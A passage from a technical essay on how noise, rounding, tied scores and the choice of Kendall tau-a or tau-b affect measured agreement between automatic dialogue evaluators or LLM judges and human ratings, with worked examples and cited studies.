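The RoBERTa evaluator would still clearly outperform ADEM after this noise is added. The stronger noise shrinks the gap between them from 0.30 to about 0.28 on average. How much the gap varies across trials depends on how strongly the two evaluators' scores correlate with each other. If that correlation is 0.5, which is only a guess, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and ADEM would almost never do better than the RoBERTa evaluator.

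Without noise, RUBER leads ADEM by only 0.03. Under the same assumption, ADEM would come out ahead in about one trial in five. A researcher who saw this would know not to rely much on RUBER's lead. By Spearman correlation, ADEM was ahead even without noise, at 0.36 to RUBER's 0.31. A lead that persists when noise is added could still be due to which 90 replies were chosen.

All of this holds only for errors that are independent of the evaluator. Noise from a random number generator always is, but errors made by raters need not be. Saccenti and colleagues also consider errors that affect both sets of measurements in the same way, and these can raise a correlation. Suppose that raters and an evaluator both favour short replies, whatever their quality. Without this bias, let both sets of scores have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4. If the shared bias adds 0.5 to each variance, it also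 adds 0.5 to the covariance, and the correlation becomes

(0.4 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.6

The evaluator now seems to agree with people better than before, though it is no better at recognising good replies.

Groups of raters can also differ in ways that random noise doesn't reproduce. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared an LLM judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings by three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 for the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 for the crowdworkers.

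The crowdworkers seem to have rated something different from what the experts rated, rather than the same thing with more noise. Under the attenuation formula, reducing even the lowest expert figure, 0.43, to the highest crowdworker figure, 0.07, would require noise about six times as large as the standard deviation of the ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were also reliable, yet the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did, and making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. Narayanan notes that because both sets of combined ratings were reliable, correcting for rating error would not have revealed the problem. Adding more noise to either set would not have revealed it either.

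### Running a check on a perfect scorer

Including a perfect evaluator in the table above is an example of a more general method. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) recommends that any statistic meant to describe a judge also be calculated for a scorer that makes no mistakes. If the two values are about the same, the statistic may reflect the material rather than the judge.

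Zhu tried this on 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu built each answer to contain a random selection of them, so the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether each answer contained each claim. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

One of the statistics was KR-20, a traditional measure of the reliability of exams with right-or-wrong questions. It is high when the questions tend to rank the candidates in the same order. Here the answers take the place of the candidates and the claims take the place of the questions. If there are K claims and the average correlation between them is c, a standardised version of the measure is

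K × c / (1 + (K − 1) × c)

In the correct verdicts c was 0.098, which gives 0.98 / 1.882 = 0.52. The exact KR-20 was 0.5231 for the correct verdicts and 0.5223 for the judge's. The judge's KR-20 is therefore not evidence that it was unreliable, since a scorer that made no mistakes would have got almost the same value. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the claims, nearly always because it accepted a claim that the answer did not contain.

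Zhu points out that the close match is partly a coincidence. If the judge had made the same number of mistakes at random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47. Its actual mistakes were concentrated in certain questions and answers, which brought the value back up. The 95% interval for the difference between the two figures runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

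Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence. They kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in the share of claims they contained. KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers had the same expected share and rose to 0.68 when the shares differed widely.

The method also exposed a problem with another statistic, the dependability index, which applies to pass-or-fail decisions. The index lies between 0 and 1, so readers could easily mistake it for the probability that a decision is correct. For the perfect scorer that probability is 1, but the index was between 0.54 and 0.68, depending on the pass mark.

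For the noise check, the perfect scorer is an evaluator whose outputs equal the original human scores. Adding noise lowers its correlation from 1.00 to 0.94, a loss of 5.7%. The expected loss is the same for the RoBERTa evaluator, ADEM and BLEU because the noise multiplies every correlation by the same factor, whereas the match in Zhu's experiment was at least partly coincidental.

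## Rounding a continuous score to the five-point scale

Adding random noise to the human scores lowers every evaluator's correlation by the same proportion. The loss from rounding an evaluator's outputs depends on how spread out they are, so the rounding check can reveal a difference between evaluators that the noise check can't. However, a developer can remove that difference by multiplying all of an evaluator's scores by a constant before rounding.

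### Ties but no reversals

Here are the five invented replies to the friend's suggestion of a movie again, with the evaluator's scores rounded.

| Reply | Human score | Evaluator's score | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| My cat is a lawyer. | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| I don't know. | 2 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Movies are long. | 3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Nah, let's do something active. | 4 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Sure, what's showing? | 5 | 4.2 | 4 |

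Rounding never reverses the order of two replies, because the higher score can't round to a smaller whole number than the lower score does. It can only turn a difference into a tie, as happens with the three middle replies.

The rounded scores still average 3, and their distances from that average are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation rises from 0.85 to 4 / √(10 × 2) = 0.89. For Spearman correlation, tied replies share the average of the ranks they would fill, so the evaluator's ranks become 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it rises from 0.70 to 8 / √(10 × 8) = 0.89.

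Both correlations rose because the evaluator had put the middle replies partly in the wrong order, and rounding turned some of those errors into ties, which lower a correlation less. Rounding usually lowers correlations instead, because sorting a continuous variable into categories loses information, as Zhang (2023) explains in *Correlation Attenuation for Categorical Variables*. Small differences between an evaluator's outputs tend to rank replies correctly somewhat more often than incorrectly, and rounding erases many of them.

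### The size of the rounding error

An output of 3.4 rounds to 3, which is an error of −0.4. If the outputs spread smoothly over several whole numbers, every error between −0.5 and 0.5 is about equally common. The errors then average zero, and their variance is the average of e² over that range:

∫ e² de from −0.5 to 0.5 = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29.

Unlike random noise, the error depends entirely on the output. The two are nearly uncorrelated all the same. Outputs of 1.4, 2.4, 3.4 and 4.4 all have an error of −0.4, so high outputs are no more likely than low ones to have a particular error. Schneeweiss, Komlos and Ahmad (2006), in *Symmetric and Asymmetric Rounding*, derive two consequences. Rounding raises the variance of the outputs by about 1/12, a result that William Sheppard published in the 1890s, and it hardly changes their covariance with any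 other variable. If D is the output spread and r the original Pearson correlation, the correlation after rounding is therefore about

r × D / √(D² + 1/12)

This is the attenuation formula from the noise check, with the spread of the evaluator's outputs in place of the standard deviation of the human scores.

The formula fails when the outputs cover too few whole numbers. *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) addresses the same problem in converting signals to digital numbers. Its rule of thumb is that rounding normally distributed values acts like adding independent noise if the standard deviation is larger than the rounding step. Schneeweiss and colleagues found that Sheppard's result remains quite accurate for a normal distribution up to steps of about two standard deviations, but fails at smaller steps for skewed distributions.

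### The RoBERTa evaluator's small rise

With an output spread of 1.26, the RoBERTa evaluator should keep

1.26 / √(1.26² + 0.083) = 0.975

of its correlation, which means a drop from 0.64 to 0.62.

The evaluator's outputs are not normally distributed. Zhao and colleagues describe the distribution as flatter than that of the human scores, and it is bounded at 1 and 5. Near these limits, rounding errors no longer cancel out, because every output between 1 and 1.5 rounds down and every output between 4.5 and 5 rounds up. This has little effect on the correlation. For scores spread evenly from 1 to 5, Schneeweiss and colleagues' formulas imply that rounding raises the variance by 1/6 instead of 1/12, but it also raises the covariance slightly, and the correlation keeps about 97% of its value.

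Spearman correlation should fall by a similar amount. If rounding sorts the replies into groups of ties that contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the total, the share of the correlation that survives is roughly

√(1 − p₁³ − p₂³ − …)

If the outputs are evenly spread, a quarter of the replies round to each of 2, 3 and 4, and an eighth to each of 1 and 5. The formula then gives 0.97, so rounding would lower the evaluator's Spearman correlation from 0.66 to 0.64.

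The study reported correlations of 0.65 (Pearson) and 0.66 (Spearman) after rounding, so neither fell. Chance is enough to explain this. The rounding errors are uncorrelated with the human scores on average, but across 90 replies, two unrelated sets of numbers typically have a correlation about 1/√90, or 0.1, away from zero. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.29, which is 22% of the rounded outputs' standard deviation of 1.29. A chance correlation of 0.1 therefore moves the evaluator's correlation by about 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.02. The standard formula for the difference between two correlations measured on the same replies gives 0.019.

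The reported 0.65 is about 1.4 of these standard errors above the expected 0.62. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six. The paper also reports only two decimal places, so the rise from 0.64 to 0.65 could be anything from almost nothing to 0.02. The rise is therefore not evidence that rounding improved the evaluator.

Repeating the check unchanged would not have helped, since an output of 3.4 rounds to 3 every time. The researchers could instead have shifted the rounding boundaries, rounding to 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 and so on, then to 1.2, 2.2, 3.2 and so on, and averaged the correlations over ten such positions. Each output would have rounded up in some cases and down in others, so its errors would have nearly cancelled out, removing most of the effect of chance on the result.

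### Human scores at whole numbers

The rise may also come from human scores clustering at whole numbers. Raters could only answer in whole numbers, and Zhao and colleagues' method of removing outliers probably strengthened the clustering. They compared each rating's distance from the median of the reply's four ratings with the typical distance for that reply. Suppose three workers rated a reply 4 and one rated it 2. The typical distance is then zero, so the 2 counts as an outlier, and the human score becomes exactly 4 instead of 3.5.

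If a reply's human score is 4, rounding an output of 3.8 removes the evaluator's error, but rounding an output of 3.4 increases it. Rounding therefore helps consistently only when most outputs are already within half a point of the human scores. If all the human scores were whole numbers, an evaluator that was never more than 0.4 points off would reach a perfect correlation after rounding, but its correlation would already have been about 0.99.

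The RoBERTa evaluator was much less accurate than that. Even after the best linear adjustment of its outputs, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of

1.42 × √(1 − 0.64²) = 1.09 points

With errors this large, the digits after the decimal point are almost useless for predicting which whole number people chose. Clustering alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise.

Rounding can also raise a correlation if the human scores go up in steps, for example if people rated all replies with outputs above 4.5 alike. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, acknowledges that splitting a variable into two groups can raise a correlation when the relationship is stepped like this, though he considers such cases uncommon in the behavioural sciences. Zhao and colleagues released their data, so a plot of outputs against human scores could show whether the scores rise in steps. However,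 the correlation rose by only 0.01, which may not need an explanation.

### ADEM's narrow output spread

ADEM's scores are so close together that rounding erases much of the difference between them. Sai and colleagues ran ADEM on the human-written replies in a set of Twitter conversations and found an average score of 2.75 with a standard deviation of 0.34. About 72% of the scores were within one standard deviation of the average, compared with 68% for a normal distribution, so a normal curve is a reasonable approximation.

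A somewhat narrow spread was expected, because people had given each of these conversations an average rating of 4 or higher. But the spread stayed about the same when Sai and colleagues altered the replies in ways that should have ruined many of them.

On a normal curve with this average and spread, about 23% of the scores round to 2, 76% to 3 and 1% to 4. The five-point scale has in effect become a two-point scale. Cohen gives a formula for the share of a Pearson correlation that survives when a researcher cuts a normally distributed variable into two groups:

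share = h / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the proportion of cases in one group and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. ADEM's cut is at 2.5, which is 0.74 standard deviations below its average, so h is 0.304 and p is 0.23:

0.304 / √(0.23 × 0.77) = 0.72

This counts the scores that round to 4 as 3s. Treating them as a third group raises the share to 0.76. They are few but furthest from the average, so keeping them separate preserves a good deal of information. For Spearman correlation, the formula for ties gives 0.75.

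ADEM would therefore lose about a quarter of its correlation on these replies, whatever that correlation was. The exact loss depends on the average score. If ADEM's scores had averaged 3.0 with the same spread, nearly all of them would have rounded to 3, and 72% of the Pearson correlation would have remained. With an average of 2.5, on the boundary between rounding to 2 and rounding to 3, 81% would have remained. A developer could switch between these two cases by shifting every score by half a point, which doesn't change the correlation before rounding.

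Sai and colleagues trace the narrow spread of ADEM's scores to the vectors it uses to represent replies. For a given conversation and reference reply, ADEM's score is a linear function of the reply's vector, so replies with similar vectors get similar scores. To measure how tightly the vectors cluster, Sai and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between each vector and the mean vector, which would be 1 if all the vectors pointed in the same direction. The average was 0.59 for 200,000 Twitter replies. This clustering, together with training on squared error, helps explain why ADEM's scores are rarely far from their average.

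### The comparison missing from the 2020 study

ADEM's scores had a wider spread, 0.51, on the 90 test replies in the 2020 study. Zhao and colleagues report that both ADEM's and RUBER's scores had a sharply peaked, roughly normal distribution with an average of about 3. If the distributions were normal, the rounding check would have given the following results.

| Evaluator | Output spread | Pearson before | Share kept | Expected after |
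|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa evaluator | 1.26 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| RUBER | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| ADEM | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

Rounding lowers ADEM's correlation by 13% and the RoBERTa evaluator's by 2.5%. The stronger noise in the human scores would have lowered each by 5.7%.

Much of the spread in ADEM's scores came from the 13 replies taken from the original conversations. Without them, the spread was only 0.30 and the Pearson correlation was 0.25. Rounding would then reduce the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.20 (64% to 80% of its unrounded value), depending on the average score.

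BLEU can't be included in this comparison because its scores run from 0 to 1, and rounding them to whole numbers would leave at most two values. A researcher would have to convert the scores to the five-point scale first, and the result would depend largely on the conversion chosen.

### Why the number of scale points is not enough

Psychologists have long studied what they lose by measuring a continuous quantity in a few categories. Cohen calculated that splitting a normally distributed variable into two categories at its mean reduces its correlation with another variable to 80% of the original value. Splitting it half a standard deviation from the mean reduces the correlation to 76%, and splitting it one standard deviation away reduces it to 66%. The weaker correlation is also harder to detect. A researcher needs 84 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the 5% significance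 level, but 133 cases if the variable is split at the mean.

The loss in correlation from rounding shrinks quickly as the number of categories grows. *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact* (Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper) reprints a table from a 1940 textbook in which a correlation keeps 86% of its value with three categories, 94% with five, 97% with seven and 98.5% with ten.

These figures differ from the 97.5% for the RoBERTa evaluator and the 76% for ADEM, both of which use a five-point scale, because the loss depends on how wide a category is relative to the spread of the outputs. The number of points on the scale is a poor guide to that relative width. The table assumes that equal categories cover the range from three standard deviations below the average to three above it, so each of five categories is 1.2 standard deviations wide. One point is only 0.8 standard deviations for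 the RoBERTa evaluator's outputs, but 2.9 for ADEM's scores in the Twitter experiment.

The human scores are coarse too. Aguinis and colleagues, building on Bollen and Barb (1981), point out that a person whose true opinion is 4.4 has to answer 4 on a five-point scale. Asking the same person several similar questions doesn't cancel this error as it would a random one, because the answer may be 4 every time. When both variables have five categories, the two losses multiply, and a correlation of 0.50 falls to about 0.44. In the 2020 study, the raters' whole-number answers had already affected the initial 0.64, so the rounding check adds only the loss from the evaluator's side.

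### Stretching ADEM's scores

A developer could make ADEM pass the rounding check without improving it. Take its scores from the Twitter experiment, with their average of 2.75 and spread of 0.34, and multiply each score's distance from the average by 3.7:

new score = 2.75 + 3.7 × (old score − 2.75)

A score of 3.09 becomes 4.01, and a score of 2.60 becomes about 2.20. The output spread is 1.26, the same as the RoBERTa evaluator's. The correlations with human scores stay the same, as with any change of units. About one in eight scores falls outside the range from 1 to 5, but this doesn't harm a correlation, and the researcher can let them round to 0 or 6.

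After this change, rounding ADEM's scores preserves about 97% of their Pearson correlation, up from 76%. ADEM still ranks every pair of replies the same way, so it is no better at identifying good ones.

Changing the spread of scores can also make a more accurate evaluator look fragile. If a developer shrank the RoBERTa evaluator's spread to 0.34 around an average of 2.75, and the outputs were roughly normal, rounding would lower its correlation from 0.64 to 0.49, although it would still be far more accurate than ADEM. Changing the rounding step has the same effect as changing the spread. For example, rounding ADEM's original scores to one decimal place would preserve more than 99% of the correlation.

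The rounding check therefore tests only whether an evaluator's correlation with human scores depends on differences smaller than one point on its own scale. This matters to developers who want to store or display whole-number scores. With ADEM, they should keep the decimals or stretch the scores before rounding.

Stretching has a cost if the scores are meant to match the human scores and not just correlate with them. If an evaluator's scores have the same average as the human scores, and S is the standard deviation of the human scores, the average squared error is

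S² + D² − 2rSD

The average squared error is smallest when the output spread D equals r × S, where r is the correlation with human scores and S is the spread of the human scores. On the 2020 test replies, the best spread for ADEM was 0.34 × 1.42 = 0.48, close to its actual 0.51. Stretching ADEM's spread to 1.26 would raise its error from 1.78 to 2.39, which is worse than the 2.02 from giving every reply the average human score.

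By the same calculation, the best spread for the RoBERTa evaluator was 0.91, so its actual spread of 1.26 was too wide. Human scores rose by only about 0.7 points on average for each one-point increase in its output. The wide spread helped the evaluator in the rounding check but made its high scores too high and its low scores too low.

Stretching also does not make an evaluator respond to changes in the text that did not affect its scores before. When Sai and colleagues reversed the word order of every reply, ADEM's average score stayed at 2.75, and the stretched scores would have the same average.

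## Language-model judges that answer in whole numbers

Zhao and colleagues had to round their evaluator's outputs to get whole numbers. An LLM judge usually answers in whole numbers, so its scores contain many ties even without rounding. The most widely used version of Kendall correlation can rise when an evaluator gives replies the same score instead of ranking them, which makes it easy to mistake a coarser judge for a better one.

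The judge's prompt often asks for whole numbers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) requests "integer scores" in its prompt for Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about given facts. The prompt's instructions set the naturalness scale at 1 to 5, but its answer format sets it at 1 to 3, so the number of available scores is unclear. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) has models such as Qwen3.5 rate entire conversations from 0 to 10.

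### Weighting each score by its probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible token before it picks one. When a judge is about to answer with a number from 1 to 5, these probabilities show how close it was to giving a different answer. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed to use them as weights:

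score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Using the judge's answer directly caused two problems. One number, such as 3, often dominated, so the scores varied little. The models also usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

Here are invented probabilities for two replies to the friend's suggestion of a movie.

| Reply | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
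|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies are long. | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3 | 2.72 |
| Nah, let's do something active. | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.28 |

The most likely score is 3 for both, but the weighted scores put the counter-proposal ahead.

Taking the most likely score can reverse the order of two replies, which rounding the weighted score cannot do. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 40% chance of a 5, 35% of a 3 and 25% of a 2, and another reply a 90% chance of a 4 and 10% of a 3. The first reply has the higher most likely score (5 against 4) but the lower weighted score (3.55 against 3.9).

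GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it answer each question 20 times and used the frequencies of its answers instead. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the method to GPT-4o's scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a 60% chance of 30 and a 40% chance of 40 give a weighted average of 34.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the weighted average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. In 30 of 40 cases, it worked better when the judge answered directly than when it reasoned in writing first. After writing reasoning that supports a 4, a judge probably puts nearly all the probability on 4, so the weighted average barely differs from the most likely answer.

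### Two ways to count ties

In Kendall correlation, a tied pair is neither an agreement nor a disagreement. The two standard versions of the coefficient differ in what they divide by:

tau-a = (agreements − disagreements) / all pairs

tau-b = (agreements − disagreements) / √(pairs people don't tie × pairs the evaluator doesn't tie)

Without ties, the two are equal. If the evaluator ties some pairs, tau-b divides by a smaller number and comes out higher than tau-a.

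Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, illustrate this with three replies and a judge that can only accept or reject. In the movie conversation, suppose people rank "Sure, what's showing?" first, the counter-proposal second and "My cat is a lawyer." last. The judge accepts the first two and rejects the third. Of the three pairs, it gets two right and ties one:

tau-a = 2 / 3 = 0.67

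tau-b = 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82

A developer who wants the best reply has to choose between the two accepted ones at random, and will pick the better one half the time. If the judge broke the tie at random, the correlation would be 1 for the correct order and 1/3 for the wrong one, an average of 0.67. Tau-a is also 0.67 when the tie is left in place, while tau-b is higher.

A judge that ranks the two good replies somewhat better than chance may therefore get a lower tau-b than one that ties them. In this example, it would have to order them correctly about 72% of the time to match, on average, the 0.82 of the judge that ties them. A judge that was right 65% of the time would be more useful to the developer but would have a lower average tau-b.

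*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) addresses the same problem by counting each unresolved tie as half right. Here that gives 2.5 out of 3, or 83%, compared with 100% on untied pairs alone. If the human scores contain no ties, tau-a always equals twice the half-credit score minus 1.

### Higher Kendall correlations without weighting

G-Eval's own results show the two kinds of correlation moving in opposite directions. These are averages over four criteria for judging news summaries:

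| Judge and scoring | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, unweighted | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4, weighted | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| GPT-3.5, unweighted | 0.346 | 0.317 |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.401 | 0.320 |

With GPT-4, weighting raised the Spearman correlation but lowered Kendall's tau. Liu and colleagues wrote that the higher tau without weighting "does not reflect the model's true capacity". They attributed it to tied pairs, which they said count as neither agreements nor disagreements. That is enough to raise tau-b but not tau-a, because tau-a keeps every tied pair in the denominator.

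One can estimate how much of the figure is due to ties. Multiplying tau-b by the square root of the share of pairs that the judge does not tie removes the advantage. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, measured how often LLM judges produce ties, averaged over 30 sets of human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 Turbo tied 45% of pairs when it answered once and 18% when they averaged ten answers. If the proportions in G-Eval were similar, the corrected figures are

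unweighted: 0.446 × √0.55 = 0.33

weighted: 0.418 × √0.82 = 0.38

On this estimate, weighting improved the ranking of the summaries, and the drop in Kendall correlation was an artefact of the coefficient.

Ties also raise Spearman correlation, but by much less than they raise tau-b. If a judge uses five scores equally often, it ties a fifth of all pairs. Tau-b is then 12% higher than it would be on average if the judge broke those ties at random (1/√0.8 = 1.12), while Spearman is 2% higher (1/√0.96 = 1.02).

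G-Eval reached a Spearman correlation of 0.588 on Topical-Chat with GPT-4, but Liu and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted scores only on summaries. In 2025, other researchers made that comparison on dialogue data that included the DailyDialog replies from the 2020 study. With GPT-4o as the judge, whole-number scores had a higher overall Kendall correlation than weighted scores (0.562 versus 0.526) and also did better on Topical-Chat (0.616 versus 0.590). With the older Llama 2, weighted scores did better on Topical-Chat.

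Ties could easily explain why GPT-4o's whole-number scores got a higher coefficient than its probability-weighted scores, so the results may not mean that developers should leave the probabilities out. This explanation requires the coefficient to be tau-b, as does G-Eval's. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o tied 43% of pairs when it answered once on a five-point scale. Correcting for that many ties lowers the whole-number coefficient from 0.562 to 0.562 × √0.57 = 0.42, well below the 0.526 for weighted scores, which rarely tie. Even if GPT-4o had used all five scores equally often, the corrected figure would be only 0.50. The same calculation reverses the result on Topical-Chat. If the coefficient were tau-a, ties would bring no such advantage, and the whole-number scores would have ranked the replies better.

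### Five answer formats and 15,406 responses

Gondara and colleagues tested how much the answer format matters. They had three LLM judges score 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats. The responses came from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with answers by various language models. In three formats, the judge saw one response at a time and gave a yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. In the "anchored" format, it compared each response with a fixed response to the same prompt, and in the "tournament" format, it compared every pair of responses to the same prompt.

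These are the results for one of the judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column shows how often the response the judge scored highest was also one of the best according to the reference scores.

| Format | Pairs tied | Tau-b | Tau-a | Best response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 0.548 | 0.222 | 51% |
| 1 to 5 | 24% | 0.527 | 0.344 | 58% |
| 0 to 100 | 14% | 0.515 | 0.384 | 61% |
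| Anchored | 37% | 0.401 | 0.315 | 53% |
| Tournament | 7% | 0.336 | 0.304 | 54% |

The yes-or-no format ranks best by tau-b but worst by tau-a, and it is also the worst at finding the best response. Several responses shared the top score for 78% of prompts, so the final choice among them was random.

The reversal is less complete for the other two judges. By tau-b, the yes-or-no format ranked first with Nemotron and second with Qwen. By tau-a, it ranked last with Qwen and ahead of only the two comparison formats with Nemotron. Among the three formats that score one response at a time, 0 to 100 ranked first and yes or no last by tau-a for all three judges.

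The comparison formats did poorly partly because a response's position influenced the judges. When Nemotron compared a response with itself, it called the pair a tie only 42% of the time and usually favoured the copy shown first. DeepSeek and Qwen almost always recognised such ties but slightly favoured the second response in ordinary comparisons.

The scale from 0 to 100 was also much coarser than it looks. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five, and four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of DeepSeek's answers. To measure the real resolution, Gondara and colleagues calculated how many equally used scores would produce the same number of ties:

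effective levels = 1 / probability that two random responses tie

For DeepSeek, this is 1/0.143, or 7. Across the three judges, using this measure and a second that gives rare scores more weight, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 levels and the five-point scale to 3.3 to 4.4. A developer who switches from 1–5 to 0–100 therefore gets two to three times the resolution instead of twenty times.

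The study has some limits as evidence about dialogue evaluators. Its reference scores came from GPT-4 rather than humans, so a format could do well by reproducing GPT-4's preferences. The judges scored answers to instructions rather than turns in a casual chat. They also always gave their most likely answer, and Gondara and colleagues note that weighting answers by probability would make even the yes-or-no format nearly continuous.

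Better formats also did not demonstrably produce better models. The researchers used DeepSeek's scores to train 66 models on different selections of the responses. Several selections beat random ones, but no format beat another according to more than one of the four judges evaluating the trained models. The experiment could not reliably detect differences in win rate smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points, so it may have missed smaller benefits. Models trained on yes-or-no selections did worse than those trained on five-point selections in all twelve comparisons, but usually by too little to be conclusive.

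### Credit for correct ties

Ties are not always a failure. If two replies are equally good, an evaluator should give them the same score, but neither tau-a nor tau-b counts such a tie as an agreement. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed a simpler measure for evaluators of machine translation:

pairwise accuracy = (agreements + pairs tied by both people and the evaluator) / all pairs

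In one example, six texts have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One evaluator gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, swapping only the last two. Another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and misses all six tied pairs. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Pairwise accuracy is 14/15, or 0.93, for the first and 9/15, or 0.60, for the second.

This measure would be unfair to evaluators with continuous outputs, which almost never produce exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration. It counts two scores as tied if they differ by no more than some threshold, tries every possible threshold, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. For the second evaluator, treating scores one point apart as ties gains three correct ties and loses two correct orderings, which raises its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67, still well below the first evaluator's.

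Tie calibration can change which evaluator looks best. On English–German translations, a GPT-4 judge that gave many tied scores ranked first of 18 by tau-b but sixth by calibrated accuracy. Metric-X, which gives continuous scores, moved from fourth to first.

Deutsch and colleagues found a second way that ties can raise tau-b. Researchers often calculate a separate correlation for each sentence's translations and average the results. If an evaluator gives all the translations of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined for that sentence, as are Pearson and Spearman correlations, and researchers leave the sentence out. Sorting Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width groups greatly raised its average tau-b, partly because difficult sentences dropped out of the average. The 2020 rounding check seems to have used one correlation across all 90 replies, which would avoid this problem.

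Calibration has drawbacks for dialogue. Researchers set the threshold on the same data they use to compare the evaluators, and for Chinese–English translation the best threshold for one year's data did not suit the next year's. Calibration also depends on human ties being meaningful. Deutsch and colleagues used ratings by expert translators, in which a tie often meant that neither translation contained an error. Gao and colleagues doubt that ties are as reliable on a scale from 1 to 5, where two replies may both get a 4 only because the scale has no score between 4 and 5.

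### A Kendall correlation that hardly moves

Gao and colleagues also tested how each coefficient changes when a judge's scores become finer. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o score summaries and translations between one and ten times and averaged the answers. On a five-point scale, one answer allows 5 different scores and an average of ten allows 41. Three people had rated each summary on each criterion, which allows 13 different averages. The researchers expected agreement to rise at least until the judge's scores were as fine as the human ones.

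Pearson and Spearman correlations rose, except when Gao and colleagues first averaged the scores for each system that had written the texts. Kendall correlation (tau-b) hardly changed. Averaging a judge's answers also removes random variation from them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of finer scores. But the researchers also ran simulations that cut the same continuous scores into different numbers of levels, and Kendall correlation again changed least.

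When finer scores break ties mostly in the right direction, agreements rise faster than disagreements, which increases the numerator of tau-b. The number of untied pairs in the denominator also rises, so the two effects can nearly cancel out, leaving tau-b almost unchanged. A flat tau-b is therefore poor evidence that the extra levels contain no information.

This experiment did not include dialogue, but 12 of the 30 sets of ratings behind the tie percentages did. Across all 30, GPT-4o's average Pearson correlation with human scores rose slightly with finer scales, from 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5 to 0.53 from 1 to 10 and 0.55 from 0 to 100. Averaging ten answers raised these figures to 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58.

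### Separating the coefficient from the ranking

To check whether coarser scores have improved an evaluator's ranking, a researcher can calculate tau-a on the same replies before and after the change. If tau-b rises while tau-a falls, the evaluator has lost more correct orderings than wrong ones, and the rise in tau-b comes from its adjustment for ties.

Rounding can also raise both tau-a and tau-b. In the example with five replies to the movie suggestion, Kendall correlation was 0.60 before rounding. Rounding tied the three middle replies and left seven agreements and no disagreements, so tau-a rose to 7/10 = 0.70 and tau-b to 7/√(10 × 7) = 0.84. Tau-a rose by 0.10 because the evaluator had ranked the middle replies worse than chance, and the ties removed those mistakes. Tau-b rose by a further 0.14 because its denominator is smaller.

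Rounding ADEM's scores from the Twitter experiment would tie 62% of all pairs. If ADEM's scores and the human scores were normally distributed and weakly correlated, tau-a would keep about 58% of its value after rounding, Pearson correlation about 75%, and tau-b about 95%. A researcher who used only tau-b could therefore report that rounding barely affected ADEM, even though it had tied most pairs of scores.

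Zhao and colleagues used Pearson and Spearman correlation, so tau-b can't explain why their figures stayed stable. Checking Spearman is a reasonable safeguard when comparing LLM judges if the judges spread their answers over the scale. In *MultiTalk*, for instance, Gemma-4 agreed with people better than Qwen3.5 did on all three groups of criteria, by both Kendall and Spearman correlation. The Spearman gaps were between 0.08 and 0.15, larger than ties would normally produce when judges use each score about equally often.

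## How human raters really disagree

Raters score in whole numbers and often give the same reply different scores. The noise check imitates this disagreement with Gaussian noise, which is equally strong for every reply and unrelated to its content. The random error in the 2020 ratings was probably at least as large as the strongest noise that Zhao and colleagues added. Raters also make systematic errors, and an evaluator can make the same ones.

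### Agreement before and after removing outliers

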